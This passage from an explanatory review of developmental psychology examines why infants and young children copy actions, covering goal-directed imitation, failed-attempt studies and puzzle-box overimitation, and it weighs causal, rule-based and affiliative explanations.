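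When the demonstrator's hands were free, the rhythm weakened more when she pressed the lamp with her head than with her hand. If the infants' brains were only resonating with familiar movements, the hand should have had the stronger effect, because infants usually press things with their hands. Langeloh and colleagues suggest that the infants had expected her to use a hand and were revising that expectation, though they accept that greater attention could also explain the result. When her hands were taped down, the effects of head and hand did not differ. On the efficiency account, the hand should have had the stronger effect in this condition, since a person can't press a lamp with taped hands, but the infants showed no sign of surprise when she used one. The experimenters did not test whether the infants would copy either action.

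In 2014, Zmyj and Buttelmann tried to combine the accounts. As Langeloh describes their proposal, motor resonance explains why infants copy at all, and a judgement of efficiency can then suppress or allow the copying. This explains the tied-hands result well, because the posture matches but the judgement reduces copying. It explains less well why 11 of the 15 infants who had got used to the blanket copied the woman. Her posture did not match theirs and her hands were occupied, so both processes should have reduced copying.

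### Pooled results and a better experiment

The original experiment and its closest replication were both small, but their counts can be added together. When the demonstrator's hands were free, 9 of 13 infants in the original and 10 of 14 in the replication copied the head touch, a total of 19 of 27 (70 per cent). When the demonstrator's hands were occupied, 3 of 14 and 4 of 14 did, a total of 7 of 28 (25 per cent). The difference is 45 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 22 to 69). Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in a thousand such comparisons.

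Király and colleagues obtained nearly the same rates when the woman addressed the infant: 11 of 17 after free hands and 4 of 17 after occupied ones. When infants only saw her from two metres away, the rates were 5 of 17 and 8 of 18. Adding the addressed infants and the children whom Heimann and colleagues tested brings the totals to 42 of 70 (60 per cent) after free hands and 28 of 82 (34 per cent) after occupied ones, which shrinks the difference to 26 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain why the Swedish result is so far from the others, so something in the procedure probably matters.

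These calculations can't distinguish between the efficiency, distraction and resonance explanations, because all three predict more copying when the demonstrator's hands are free. Only results from the altered demonstrations can do that.

| What the infant saw | Efficiency | Distraction | Resonance | Copying of the head touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket, familiar from the warm-up | Low | High | Low | 11 of 15 |
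| Free hands, smileys on the table | High | Reduced | High | 8 of 15 |
| Hands in the air | High | Low | Low | Low |
| A ball under each hand | Low, unless she could easily let go | High | High | High |
| Buttoned blanket, hands free beneath it | High, if infants realise the hands are free | Low | Low | Low |
| Hands tied to the table | Low | Low, if the ties draw attention | High | 25 per cent |

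The distraction account fits the most rows, but partly because it is so flexible. Beisert and colleagues applied it to the balls after the results were known, reasoning that infants could concentrate on the head touch once the woman had stopped playing with them. If the infants had copied less, the balls could have counted as a distraction. The resonance account makes firmer predictions but does not fit two rows. The tied hands are the best evidence for the efficiency account, but that account clearly fails on the familiar blanket and the raised hands and needs an extra assumption for two other rows.

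A cleaner experiment would keep the woman's appearance and posture the same and change only what she is able to do. Her hands could lie flat on the table under straps in every demonstration. Beforehand, half the infants would see her slip her hands out and back in, and the other half would see her try to pull them out and fail. If infants judge efficiency, they should copy the head touch more when they have seen that she can free her hands. If they respond only to posture or to eye-catching sights, the two groups should copy equally, provided the failed attempt is no more eye-catching than the successful one.

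Such an experiment would also need more infants. A single team ran each study in these totals, mostly with 10 to 20 infants per condition. If the true rates were 60 and 34 per cent, an experiment with 15 infants per group would miss the difference about seven times in ten. Detecting it four times in five would take about 57 infants per group, which several laboratories could reach together by following one agreed procedure.

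## When children treat a movement itself as the goal

In most of the lamp experiments the light came on, so infants could easily guess what the woman wanted. Many actions have no such visible result. A child who watches her aunt dance sees only arms and feet moving. How she copies the dance may depend on whether she thinks the steps were a way of getting somewhere or the goal itself.

In *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals*, Carpenter, Call and Tomasello (2005) had an adult play an imitation game with infants of 12 or 18 months. The adult made a toy mouse hop or slide across a mat, with sound effects. In one condition the mouse ended up inside a toy house. In the other it stopped at the same place, but there was no house. When there was a house, infants of both ages usually just put the mouse in it and ignored how it had got there. They were more likely to copy the hopping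 or sliding when there was no house.

The adult moved the mouse the same way in both conditions, so infants were not just copying whichever movements they liked. But children may want to put a toy in a house whatever the adult intended. In *Infants show stability of goal-directed imitation*, Sakkalou, Ellis-Davies and colleagues (2013) therefore added a condition in which a toy animal hopped to a tower and ended up on top. Of their 37 infants, all aged 13 months, 13 put an animal in a house and 3 made it hop. With towers, 11 put it on top and 4 made it hop. With neither, 7 made it hop and 1 put it at the far end of the board. The pattern therefore does not depend on containers, although children may also like putting toys on top of towers. Infants were more likely to copy the movement when there was no object at the end, but most still copied neither the movement nor the final position.

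Older children make similar choices when they copy gestures. In 2000, Harold Bekkering, Andreas Wohlschläger and Merideth Gattis had children copy an adult who touched one ear or the other, sometimes by reaching across the body. The children tended to touch the correct ear but often used the wrong hand. The researchers proposed that a child breaks an action into parts, ranks them, and keeps the highest-ranking part (here, which ear to touch rather than which hand to use) when she cannot manage them all.

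Southgate, Chevallier and Csibra (2009) note in *Sensitivity to communicative relevance tells young children what to imitate* that four- and five-year-olds were better at using the correct hand when the adult only ever touched one ear. The children didn't have to choose the right ear, so they could concentrate on the hand. Similarly, according to *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?*, children copy an adult's way of reaching for a table more closely when no dot marks the spot she is reaching for. Children could do all this without thinking about what the adult intended. They may simply remember the most noticeable part of what they saw, and an ear or a dot is easier to remember than which arm moved.

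### When the adult fails

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) also removed the visible outcome, but did so by having the adult fail. He gave 40 infants aged 18 months five toys he had built for the experiment. One was a dumbbell of two wooden cubes joined by a tube, and it came apart when pulled firmly. Ten infants saw the adult pull it apart. Another ten saw him try three times and fail, his hand slipping off the end each time. With the other toys, this second group saw him miss a button or drop a string of beads beside a cup. A third group saw him handle the toys without trying to produce any of these results. For instance, he pushed the ends of the dumbbell inwards. A fourth group saw no demonstration.

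The infants who had seen only failures completed the intended act in 40 of 50 turns, about as often as those who had seen it succeed (38 of 50). The other two groups did so in 10 and 12 of 50 turns. Infants took about five seconds to complete the act after seeing the failures and four after seeing the successes, a difference that was not significant. Those who saw only failures seem to have known what to do without much trial and error.

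Meltzoff had included the aimless handling only as a control, but 9 of the 10 infants who saw it copied at least one of the odd movements. Only 2 of the 30 infants in the other groups produced any of them. Neither the slipping hand nor the inward push changed the dumbbell, but infants mostly pulled the toy apart after seeing the slip, whereas many pushed after seeing the push. Infants apparently copied a movement for its own sake when they could not tell what it was supposed to achieve, but not when they could guess the intended outcome.

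Infants who complete an act after watching an adult fail at it may not be thinking about the adult's intentions. As Sakkalou and colleagues describe, Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) showed infants the toys as they looked before and after the act, with nobody touching them. These infants completed the act as often as infants who had seen a failed attempt. Huang and her colleagues concluded that infants learn about outcomes and need not consider intentions. But the infants who saw only the toys had seen the finished result, which a failed attempt never shows, so the two groups may have solved the problem in different ways.

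In a second experiment, Meltzoff showed 60 infants either a woman whose hand slipped off the dumbbell or a machine whose pincers made a similar movement. Eighteen of the 30 who watched the woman pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 3 of the 30 who watched the machine. Seeing the movement alone was therefore not enough to prompt most infants to pull. However, the infants may just have been unwilling to copy machines. The experiment did not test this, because no infants saw the machine pull the dumbbell apart.

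An adult's voice can also indicate which parts of an action were intended. In *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) showed 20 infants two-step actions that made something interesting happen. The adult said "There!" after some steps and "Woops!" after others. Infants copied almost twice as many of the intended steps as the accidental ones.

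Sakkalou and colleagues tried this with their 37 infants at 14 months, using Greek words the infants did not know, so that only tone of voice could distinguish intended steps from accidental ones. The infants copied an average of 5.4 intended and 5.1 accidental steps out of eight, a difference that was not reliable. In earlier work with the same method, infants as a group favoured the intended steps only from 16 months. The younger infants in the 1998 study may have relied on familiar words, or the older ones may have produced most of the effect.

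Infants who followed the goal in the toy-animal task at 13 months tended to favour intended steps a month later (a correlation of 0.46). Sakkalou and colleagues take this as evidence of a general ability to interpret behaviour in terms of mental states. But 10 of the 13 lowest scorers on the first task had not copied anything, so the correlation may partly reflect whether infants joined in at all.

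Infants who recognise a goal early also seem to copy more. Sieber, Czarnomski and colleagues (2025), in *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation*, tracked the eyes of 104 infants aged 12 months while a man put a hat back on a toy pig. Infants who looked earlier at the pig's head, where the hat was going, tended to copy more. General cognitive development explained part of this link.

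### When the child already knows the outcome

Children sometimes treat a movement as important even when it has a visible outcome. Southgate and colleagues repeated the house task with 39 infants aged 18 months, in three groups. For one group, the adult first put the animal into the house through the back and said that it lived there. For another, she talked about something else, such as the squirrel's bushy tail. Infants in the third group played with the animal until they put it in the house themselves. Then every infant watched the adult make the animal hop or slide into the house.

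| Before the demonstration | Copied the hop or slide | Put the animal in the house |
|---|---|---|
| The adult showed where the animal lives | 77.6% | 76.3% |
| The adult talked about something else | 46.2% | 100% |
| The infant found out alone | 37% | 92% |

Southgate and colleagues attribute the difference to what the adult had already communicated. Infants expect to learn something new from a demonstration. If the adult has already shown them where the animal lives, they infer that the new information is the way it moves. Infants who discovered the house for themselves knew just as much about it, but the adult had not told them, so they could still think the house was what she meant to show them.

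The principle of rational action suggests another explanation. The adult in the first group had just put the animal straight into the house, so infants knew that she had a quicker way. When she then made it hop, the goal of getting it inside no longer explained the hop. Infants in the third group had also found a quick way, but had not seen the adult use one. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by letting infants watch the adult put the animal straight in while she ignores them. Infants should then copy the hop more than usual if they care about efficiency, but not if they care about what she has told them.

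### Adults who can find no other goal

An infant who copies a hop may think that hopping was the goal, or may just find it fun. Researchers can ask adults what they think a movement is for, as Schachner and Carey (2013) did in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*. They showed adults an animated character called Tim, who jumped, moved left and back, jumped, and moved right and back. For 26 of the adults, the scene contained coloured balls and boxes, and Tim seemed to be sorting the balls by colour. All 26 said he intended to sort them. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space, and 50 of them (49 per cent) said he intended to make the movements themselves, for example "to jump, and then slide".

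To check whether people describe the movements only because they have no better answer, Schachner and Carey asked adults in a second experiment what Tim was keeping secret. Nobody named the movements, and 42 of 60 said that they did not know or that he had no secret. People's expectations also matched the goals they had named. Of those who had named the movement, 84 per cent expected the left-right pattern to continue, compared with 58 per cent of those who had seen the same video but named an outside goal.

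The movement also had to look deliberate. When Tim moved by himself, 14 of 30 adults took the movement to be his goal. None of 30 did when a machine pushed him along the same path while he slept. In a third experiment, Tim held a star and hopped towards a box with a star on it. Nobody thought hopping was the goal when he went straight towards the box, but 12 of 30 did when he hopped towards it, away and towards it again, although he finished in the same place. People's judgments depended on whether hopping was a poor way to reach the box, rather than on whether it left Tim somewhere new.

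Schachner and Carey explain why people infer that a movement is itself the goal only when no other goal explains it. Any movement could be someone's goal, so the probability that a person is moving for its own sake has to be divided among a huge number of possible patterns. An inverse planning calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose an observer starts with a 0.2 probability that Tim just wants to move, spread evenly over 1,000 patterns. The pattern she sees has a starting probability of 0.0002, and its weight stays at 0.0002 because Tim will certainly make that pattern if he wants to. If sorting balls has a starting probability of 0.05 and a sorter would move this way half the time, its weight is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. If she considers only these two explanations, the probability that the movement itself is Tim's goal is less than 1 per cent.

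Without the balls, the observer might instead suppose that Tim is reaching for something she cannot see. This explanation might also have a starting probability of 0.05. If someone reaching would make this exact sequence only once in 500 times, the weight of the reaching explanation is 0.0001. The weight of the movement explanation is still 0.0002, so it is now twice as likely as reaching.

March, Rigby Dames and colleagues, in *The role of context in "overimitation"*, also found that young children copied an odd movement more when it had no clear outcome. They showed 30 children aged two to five several odd ways of moving, such as hopping coins across a table either into a box or to an unmarked spot. Across all the tasks, children scored 1.53 out of 2 for copying the movement when it had no clear outcome and 0.87 when it did. The experimenter scored the children during the tasks and knew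 which demonstration they had seen, which could have influenced the scores.

In a second experiment, every demonstration ended with the coins in the box. The experimenter first hopped them either to shapes of matching colours, which sorted them, or to unmarked places, which achieved nothing. Children copied the hopping more when the detour was pointless. Distraction by the outcome does not easily explain this, because both versions had one. March and colleagues suggest that a child might also copy a useless step because they see the movement itself as the goal, without believing that it helps to open anything.

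### Where the rule goes wrong

Most of these results fit a simple rule. If a learner can find an outcome that explains a movement, she treats the movement as a means and feels free to change it. Otherwise, she treats it as an end and copies it. An outcome doesn't explain a movement just by following it. For example, turning on a light explains why a demonstrator would use her head when her hands are occupied, but explains it less well when they are free.

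The head touch that stopped just short of the lamp is harder to explain this way, because it achieved nothing and infants still hardly ever copied it. Infants may have seen it as a failed attempt to touch the lamp, like the hand slipping off the dumbbell. Or they may need some sign that a movement is worth copying for its own sake, such as the sound effects that came with the mouse's hop, or a game in which their job was to copy.

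The rule also misleads a learner who cannot see the outcome. A toddler who watches her father wash his hands cannot see any germs disappear. If his hands already looked clean, she may decide that rubbing them together is the point, and do it without soap. Southgate and colleagues give the example of toolmaking, where a newcomer may see no goal while the maker is at work. Copying the movements exactly is a sensible precaution, since it may produce the hidden result anyway. But a child who thinks the movements are the goal will not know which of them to change when she has different materials, or how to tell whether she has succeeded.

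Adults often avoid this mistake by imagining an outcome. Of the 102 who saw Tim in an empty space, 33 said he had a goal beyond the movement itself, such as jumping to see over something. They had to invent things that were not in the video, though such a guess could be right for a real person whose surroundings are partly out of view. A young child knows of fewer outcomes that might be hidden, so she is probably less likely to think of the right one.

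A visible outcome can also mislead a child about what she is meant to learn. When a teacher shows her how to hold a pencil by writing the letter A, she may think the teacher's only goal was to write the letter. She may then write a good A with the pencil in her fist.

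## Why children copy useless steps: the puzzle-box experiments and the causal explanation

In the experiments with toy mice and houses, infants who could see what a movement achieved mostly ignored how the adult had moved. Children faced with a puzzle box seem to do the opposite, copying even steps that did nothing to release the toy. Perhaps they think those steps helped. Psychologists have tested this by making the steps more and more obviously useless and checking whether children still copy them.

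### The opaque box and the clear box

*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children (Homo sapiens)* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) describes two boxes that differed only in whether an observer could see inside. Each had a hole in the top, covered by a bolt, and a hole in the front, covered by a door. The front hole led to a tube with a reward in it. A barrier blocked the way from the top hole to the tube.

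The demonstrator hit the bolt three times with a metal rod, moved it aside and poked the rod into the top hole, where it struck the barrier. She then opened the door, put the rod into the front hole and pulled out the reward. Observers could not tell that the first half of this routine was useless when the box was opaque, but when it was clear they could see the rod hit the barrier.

Horner and Whiten tested 12 chimpanzees aged two to six at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four at nurseries in Scotland. Half of each species began with the opaque box and half with the clear one. Each participant watched three demonstrations before the first turn and one more before each of the next two turns, then repeated the procedure with the other box. The researchers recorded the share of rod insertions that went into the useless top hole.

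| Order of boxes | Box | Chimpanzees | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque first | Opaque | 59% | 71% |
| Opaque first | Clear | 6% | 80% |
| Clear first | Clear | 0% | 75% |
| Clear first | Opaque | 8% | 80% |

These figures are group medians, not the share of children who copied. A figure of 80 per cent means a typical child put the rod into the useless top hole four times for every time she put it into the useful one. The chimpanzees that began with the opaque box nearly stopped using the top hole once they could see inside. Those that began with the clear box largely ignored it throughout. Seeing inside did not reliably change what the children did.

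The chimpanzees evidently understood enough about rods and barriers to leave the step out. In two further tests, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, they usually chose a rake that could reach the food rather than one that could not (80 per cent of choices), and a box with an open path to the food rather than a blocked one (75 per cent). Horner and Whiten did not give the children these tests, relying instead on earlier research showing that children of this age can tell which parts of a simple apparatus matter. It is therefore less certain that these children understood the box, particularly since the tube hid the reward even in the clear version. A child could see the rod stop at the barrier without being sure where the reward was.

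Horner and Whiten also tried to reduce any pressure to copy. Children in a pilot study had told the experimenter that the game was about copying and were eager to show her how well they could copy. So in the main study, she told the children to do whatever they thought necessary and left the room. They still copied, and they typically put the bolt and door back before calling her, which hid what they had done. This suggests they were probably not copying to impress her, though they may still have thought that copying was the game. Horner and Whiten suggested that children care more than chimpanzees about conventions, or pay more attention to what a demonstrator does and means to do.

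### Storing every deliberate act as necessary

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) proposed in *The hidden structure of overimitation* that children copy the useless steps because they misunderstand how the box works. On this account, a child who watches an adult act deliberately on an unfamiliar object automatically encodes each act as necessary, even if the child can see that it does nothing. The researchers called this automatic causal encoding.

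This habit would usually serve a child well. She can't see why her father holds down a button on the side of his phone, but he probably has a reason, and she will learn to use the phone faster if she assumes so. The habit misleads her only when an adult deliberately does something pointless, which is fairly rare outside a laboratory.

The proposal makes the risky prediction that children who believe the useless steps are necessary should go on copying them even while trying to leave useless steps out. A child who copies to please an adult, or because she thinks it is a game, should stop when the adult makes it clear that he doesn't want useless steps.

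To test this, Lyons and his colleagues first taught 63 children aged three to five to spot useless steps. The experimenter took a toy dinosaur out of each of eight familiar containers, and with seven of them he added a pointless step, such as tapping a plastic jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. After each container, he asked the children which actions were necessary and which were silly. He praised correct answers, and he corrected wrong ones on all but the last two containers.

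The experimenter then brought in an unfamiliar, mostly transparent object and took a toy turtle out of it, using one or more useless steps. He told the child she could get the turtle out however she wanted, then left the room. Each child tried two of three objects, called the Puzzle Box, the Cage and the Dome. A baseline group of 62 children had the same training but never saw him open the objects. Few of them performed the useless steps, so the objects alone did not confuse most children into performing them.

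Lyons and colleagues reported odds ratios of 147 for the Puzzle Box, 21.9 for the Cage and 5.1 for the Dome. Each ratio compares the odds of performing the useless step, meaning the number of children who did it divided by the number who did not, between children who saw a demonstration and children who did not. If, for illustration, one child in ten performed the step without a demonstration, these ratios would mean that 94, 71 and 36 per cent did so after seeing one. The demonstration made a difference for all three objects, but much less for the Dome than for the Puzzle Box.

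Children who had done best in training copied as much as the rest, which counts against the idea that children overimitate simply because they are poor at recognising useless steps. The result is consistent with automatic encoding if children can judge whether using a feather on a familiar jar is necessary but cannot apply the same judgement to a new object. It is also consistent with children recognising the steps on both objects as useless and copying those on the new object anyway. The experimenters did not ask the children whether they thought the steps on the new objects were necessary.

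### The easier grip

The children did not copy everything. On the Cage, the useless step was to turn a metal basket halfway round. Some children saw the adult do this with a handle on top, which was hard to turn because it was close to the axis. Of those who copied the turn, 78 per cent did it an easier way, using a handle on the side (56 per cent) or gripping the wire further out (22 per cent). Similarly, children who removed a bolt from the Puzzle Box tended to pull it out even if the adult had pushed it with an awkwardly short stick.

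These children were emulating a useless result. They treated turning the basket as a goal and looked for an efficient way to do it, much as infants put a toy mouse in a house without making it hop. Lyons and colleagues argue that the easier grips show children wanted to be efficient, so they probably wouldn't have turned the basket unless they thought it necessary. This conclusion is reasonable but doesn't quite follow, because a child who thinks turning the basket is part of the proper way to open the Cage could also choose the easiest grip. Similarly, a guest may think he should wipe his feet without copying how his host wipes hers.

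Most later studies would probably have missed this detail. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, point out that researchers usually record only whether a child performed a step. A child who taps with a whole hand gets the same score as one who uses three fingers like the demonstrator, and the number and order of taps often don't affect the score either. Children with the same score can therefore have different ideas about which part of the demonstration was important.

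### A hurried favour, a warning and a broken connection

If children copied only because they were taking part in an experiment, they should stop when it was over. Lyons and colleagues therefore gave each child a prize and said the study had finished. As the experimenter prepared to leave, he pretended to worry that his assistant had forgotten to put the turtles back in the objects for the next participant. He said he was in a hurry, asked the child to check, and left the child to do it unobserved.

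Copying did not fall significantly on the Cage or the Dome. But about 30 children tried each object, and the Dome result was close to the usual threshold for significance (p ≈ 0.07), so some decline is quite possible. Copying clearly fell on the Puzzle Box, though children still performed the useless step four times as often as the baseline group.

The fall in copying is hard to explain if every child who had copied thought the step was necessary, because removing the bolt and then getting the turtle gives a child no evidence that the bolt was irrelevant. Some children may have noticed while handling the box that the bolt was not connected to anything. Others may have known all along and stopped removing it once someone had asked them for a quick favour.

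Later studies disagree on whether people copy useless steps outside an announced experiment. Hoehl and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Nicola McGuigan and a colleague, in which most children of a similar age overimitated during the experiment but switched to the efficient method once it was officially over. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, found that children and adults copied a stranger's useless steps when they didn't know they were in an experiment. A wish to please an experimenter can't explain that result, but the result doesn't show that anyone misunderstood the box.

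Lyons and colleagues next warned 29 new children directly. After the same training, the experimenter reminded them about the feather and said he might do something "silly and extra" again. He told them to watch carefully and do only what they had to. These children copied the useless steps about as often as children who received no warning.

This is the most striking result in the series, but the children were divided between two objects, so the experiment could have missed even a fairly large effect of the warning. The children may also have found the warning less clear than it sounds. The experimenter had taught them to sort actions into those he had to do and those that were silly, and a step that is mechanically useless but correct by convention fits neither category well. A child who thinks people are supposed to remove the bolt may feel that she has to, and may not find it silly.

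Before they heard the warning, the same 29 children had tried an object called the Igloo. It had two halves, and the experimenter performed a useless step on one half before getting the turtle out of the other. The halves were joined by a connector for some children and separated by a gap for the rest. Children copied the useless step much more often when the halves were joined (odds ratio 5.3, p = 0.04). When the halves were separate, they performed it no more often than children who had seen no demonstration.

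Even young infants seem surprised when one object moves another without touching it, so a gap should make it hard to believe that the step helps. A child who just enjoys copying should copy the step anyway. The gap's effect is better evidence for a causal explanation than children's persistence after the warning, because it shows that a physical fact changes what they copy. But the gap also turns one object into two, and a child learning the proper way to open an igloo may not think that an action on a neighbouring object is part of it.

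### A race against a puppet

In a 2011 study by Lyons and four colleagues, children raced an orangutan puppet to get a prize, and those who performed the useless steps lost time. According to Hoehl and colleagues, these children lost repeatedly and still kept to the inefficient method. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy also note that children in these studies kept copying under time pressure, even though they risked losing the game.

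If the children thought the steps were necessary, they had no faster method to switch to, which would explain why they kept copying. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that the children may instead have thought that everyone, including the orangutan, ought to follow the steps, and were playing fair. The race therefore shows that the children had a strong reason to copy, but not which of these reasons it was.

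Children in the 2011 study also copied selectively, leaving out useless steps that looked accidental. This fits the original proposal, which covers only deliberate acts, but it also fits the idea that children copy to learn the correct routine, since an accident would not be part of that routine.

### Belief, doubt and caution

Reasoning alone, without any automatic process, might lead a child to trust a demonstrator over her own eyes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she looks at a clear box and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a bolt matters. She assumes that an adult who knows the box would always remove a bolt that mattered, but would remove a useless one only 2 per cent of the time. When she sees the adult remove the bolt, the weight for its mattering is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the weight for its being useless is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019. Her belief that it matters rises to 0.05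 / (0.05 + 0.019), or about 72 per cent.

The training in the 2007 study should have changed this calculation. The experimenter had done something useless with seven of eight containers. If the child expects him to do so at the same rate with the new object, the weight for "it does not matter" becomes 0.95 × 0.875 = 0.83, and her belief that the step matters rises only from 5 to about 6 per cent. A child reasoning this way should have stopped trusting his extra steps, but after training the children still had a strong tendency to copy them. Either they stored his acts as necessary without considering how reliable he was, as automatic encoding implies, or they did not apply what they had learned about him to the new object, or they were copying for some other reason.

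A child can also copy a step when she is unsure whether it is necessary. Marsh and colleagues describe a proposal along these lines, in which children assume that a deliberate act is important without knowing what it is for, copy everything to be safe, and refine the routine later. This differs from automatic encoding because the child's understanding of the box is incomplete rather than wrong.

Some of what children say fits this better than it fits a firm mistaken belief. In 2011, Kenward and two colleagues asked five-year-olds whether they would perform a useless step and why. Only about 10 per cent of the children included in the analysis gave a causal reason, according to Marsh and colleagues, and the rest could not justify the step. The children could readily explain the useful steps. However, children may hold beliefs about a mechanism that they can't put into words. As Hoehl and colleagues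 point out, a child who knows about remote controls might also think that a bolt on the outside of a box could affect something inside without touching it.

The caution makes more sense when a mistake would be more serious. Suppose a child thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a step matters. If she copies it, she spends the effort of one step. If she leaves it out, she has a 20 per cent chance of failing and having to do the step after all. On average, copying is better only if a failed attempt is more than four times as bad as doing the step. That may well be true when she is learning to light a stove or prepare a food that is poisonous raw. It is rarely true when she is getting a turtle out of a plastic box, because she can just try again. Children may apply the cautious rule to puzzle boxes because they have found it useful elsewhere.

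The rule also works only if she refines the routine later. Repeating the full routine successfully won't teach her which steps she could have skipped. To learn that, she has to leave a step out, see someone else leave it out, or understand the mechanism well enough to know what would happen without it.

### Children who should know better

In Marsh and colleagues' study, five- to eight-year-olds copied useless steps on familiar objects even though they rated the steps as silly. This suggests that mistakes or doubts about how an object works don't produce all overimitation, because if they did, children should stop copying useless steps on objects they understand.

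Age differences are a further problem for the causal explanation. The older children in that study distinguished more sharply between silly and sensible steps but also copied the silly ones more. This increase appeared after live demonstrations but not after videos. Better causal understanding should have reduced copying in both cases, so the older children were probably responding to something about the person in front of them. Lyons and colleagues tested mostly younger children, who may still have misjudged causes.

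Other experimenters have tested steps that clearly could not help. Hoehl and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which the adult performed the useless actions after reaching the goal, and a 2018 study in which there was no goal. Children often copied the actions in both studies. Beliefs about how a box opens cannot explain why children copy actions performed after it is open.

The reward in Horner and Whiten's clear box was hidden. In *Contrasting Social and Cognitive Accounts on Overimitation* (2018), Schleihauf, Graetz and colleagues kept the reward in view, so five-year-olds could see that the useless steps did not affect it. The children copied the steps anyway, even when alone, and kept copying them after seeing a more efficient method.

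The order of the demonstrations mattered a great deal. In another experiment, five-year-olds first saw an adult get the reward using only the useful step, and they performed no useless steps on their own turn. A different adult then demonstrated the longer routine. Some children adopted some of its useless steps, but the group as a whole performed them no more often than children who had seen no demonstration.

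This is a problem for the simplest form of automatic encoding. The second adult acted as deliberately as the first, so the children should have stored his extra steps as necessary too. A defender could reply that the proposal concerns unfamiliar objects, and that by then the children had a method that worked. But then copying would depend on not knowing how to get the reward, and the children who saw the long routine first did know after watching the short one.

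Hoehl and colleagues offer an explanation for both orders. Children who see the short method first assume that the goal is to get the reward. When the first demonstration is full of obviously useless steps, children assume that the way of doing it matters, and seeing a shortcut later does not necessarily change their minds.

The effect of seeing the short method first may not hold for younger children. Speidel and colleagues (2020) showed children aged two and a half to five a video of an efficient two-step method, let them try it, and then showed them a four-step version with useless steps added on the same box. The children copied the efficient method, but after the second video they also copied the useless steps. Schleihauf and colleagues, by contrast, tested five-year-olds. The younger children may have been less sure that the short method would keep working, or more willing to do whatever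 they had seen last.

### Working it out alone, or failing to

Children who have solved a problem themselves have a different kind of evidence from those who have watched someone else solve it. Wood, Kendal and Flynn (2013), in *Copy me or copy you?*, gave five-year-olds either a demonstration of how to get a reward or a chance to work it out for themselves. Children who found a solution either way were then shown another method that included useless steps. Those who had worked out their own solution left out more of these steps.

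This supports a role for causal knowledge, but the comparison is not quite fair because the experimenters could decide which children had to explore alone, but not which of them would succeed. The children who succeeded may already have been better at understanding mechanisms or more inclined to trust their own methods. Wood and colleagues also found that some of these children still copied useless steps, and concluded that both social and causal thinking were involved.

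Frick, Schleihauf and colleagues (2021), in *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, studied overimitation after failure. They gave 131 children aged nine and ten a pipe-cleaner, a piece of string and a bottle with a small bucket inside. The children had a minute to get a sticker out of the bucket. The best solution was to bend the pipe-cleaner into a hook, and 69 per cent of the children got the sticker. All the children then watched a video of an adult performing a useless step and making a hook, and tried again.

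Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that children who had failed had a 73 per cent chance of copying the useless step, compared with 51 per cent for those who had succeeded. Failure may have left children unsure which parts of the demonstration they needed. The researchers did not assign children to fail or succeed, so the two groups could have differed in other ways.

The 51 per cent is as informative as the difference. These children had got the sticker out within a minute without the useless step, almost all of them with a hook, yet about half added it anyway. Some may have thought it would make the job easier, but few can have thought it essential. The experimenter stayed in the room, which may have given them a social reason to follow the video.

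The choice of tools also affected copying. In one version, the adult bent a loop in one end of the pipe-cleaner before making a hook in the other. In another, she put the string around the bottom of the bottle and then made the hook. The chance of copying the first action was 74 per cent when both actions used the same tool and 50 per cent when they used different tools. Frick and colleagues suggest that the usefulness of the hook made the loop seem useful as well. They also admit that the loop could have looked like a handle. If so, it was not visibly useless, so copying it was not clearly overimitation.

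### What doubt about the mechanism can explain

Marin and colleagues conclude from several studies that familiarity with an apparatus does not eliminate overimitation. This is compatible with the evidence that prior success or an efficient demonstration reduces it, because a child who understands the mechanism loses one reason to copy but may have others.

The physical details of a step affect copying in ways that are hard to explain without causal thinking. In a 2014 study of five-year-olds, Hoehl and colleagues found that children copied clapping, or tapping a tool against the hand, less than pushing a lever or button on the box. A clap is as easy to copy as a push and just as useless, but only the push looks as if it might operate a mechanism. Children therefore seem more likely to copy a step that looks mechanically plausible, but in other studies they also copied actions with no physical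 connection to the reward, particularly when the experimenter stayed to watch or talked about how people do things.

Older children may also be better at responding to doubt. *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’* (2018) compared opaque and transparent boxes with children aged four to seven. For some children, the person who demonstrated the inefficient method had been taught how to use the box, and the person who demonstrated the efficient method had not. Only the six- and seven-year-olds copied more when they could not see the mechanism and when they knew that the inefficient demonstrator had been taught. The result for the younger children agrees with Horner and Whiten's finding that three- and four-year-olds copied about as much with either box. The overall pattern fits less well with the idea that causal thinking governs copying in early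 childhood and social motives take over later, because sensitivity to causal and social information appeared at the same age.

A more direct test would be to have children predict what happens when someone else skips the useless step. After a child has watched the full routine, a puppet could go straight to the useful step, and the child could bet a sticker on whether the toy will come out. If she thinks the skipped step is necessary, she should bet against the puppet. If she is only being cautious, she should be reluctant to bet either way. If she bets confidently that the toy will come out, then performs the useless step on her own turn, doubt about the mechanism cannot be her reason. She may think this is how one ought to open the box, or want to do it the way the adult did.

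## Why children copy useless steps: rules, rituals and belonging

A child who copies a step she knows is useless may think it is part of the proper way to open the box, so that anyone who leaves it out makes a mistake. Or she may want to be like the adult, or want the adult to like her, in which case she may not care whether others copy the step. Psychologists call the first explanation "normative" (the rule account) and the second "affiliative" (the belonging account).

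### One demonstration, two activities

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, set out the rule account using A for a useless step, B for a step that works and E for the effect. With the jar, A is the tap, B is the twist and E is the open lid. A child may understand that B alone produces E and still interpret what the man did in either of two ways. She may think he was just getting the jar open, in which case she can drop the tap. Or she may think he was doing something longer, made up of A, B and E, such as opening a jar the way his family does it. The tap is then part of what she is trying to do, and opening the jar without it would leave the activity incomplete.

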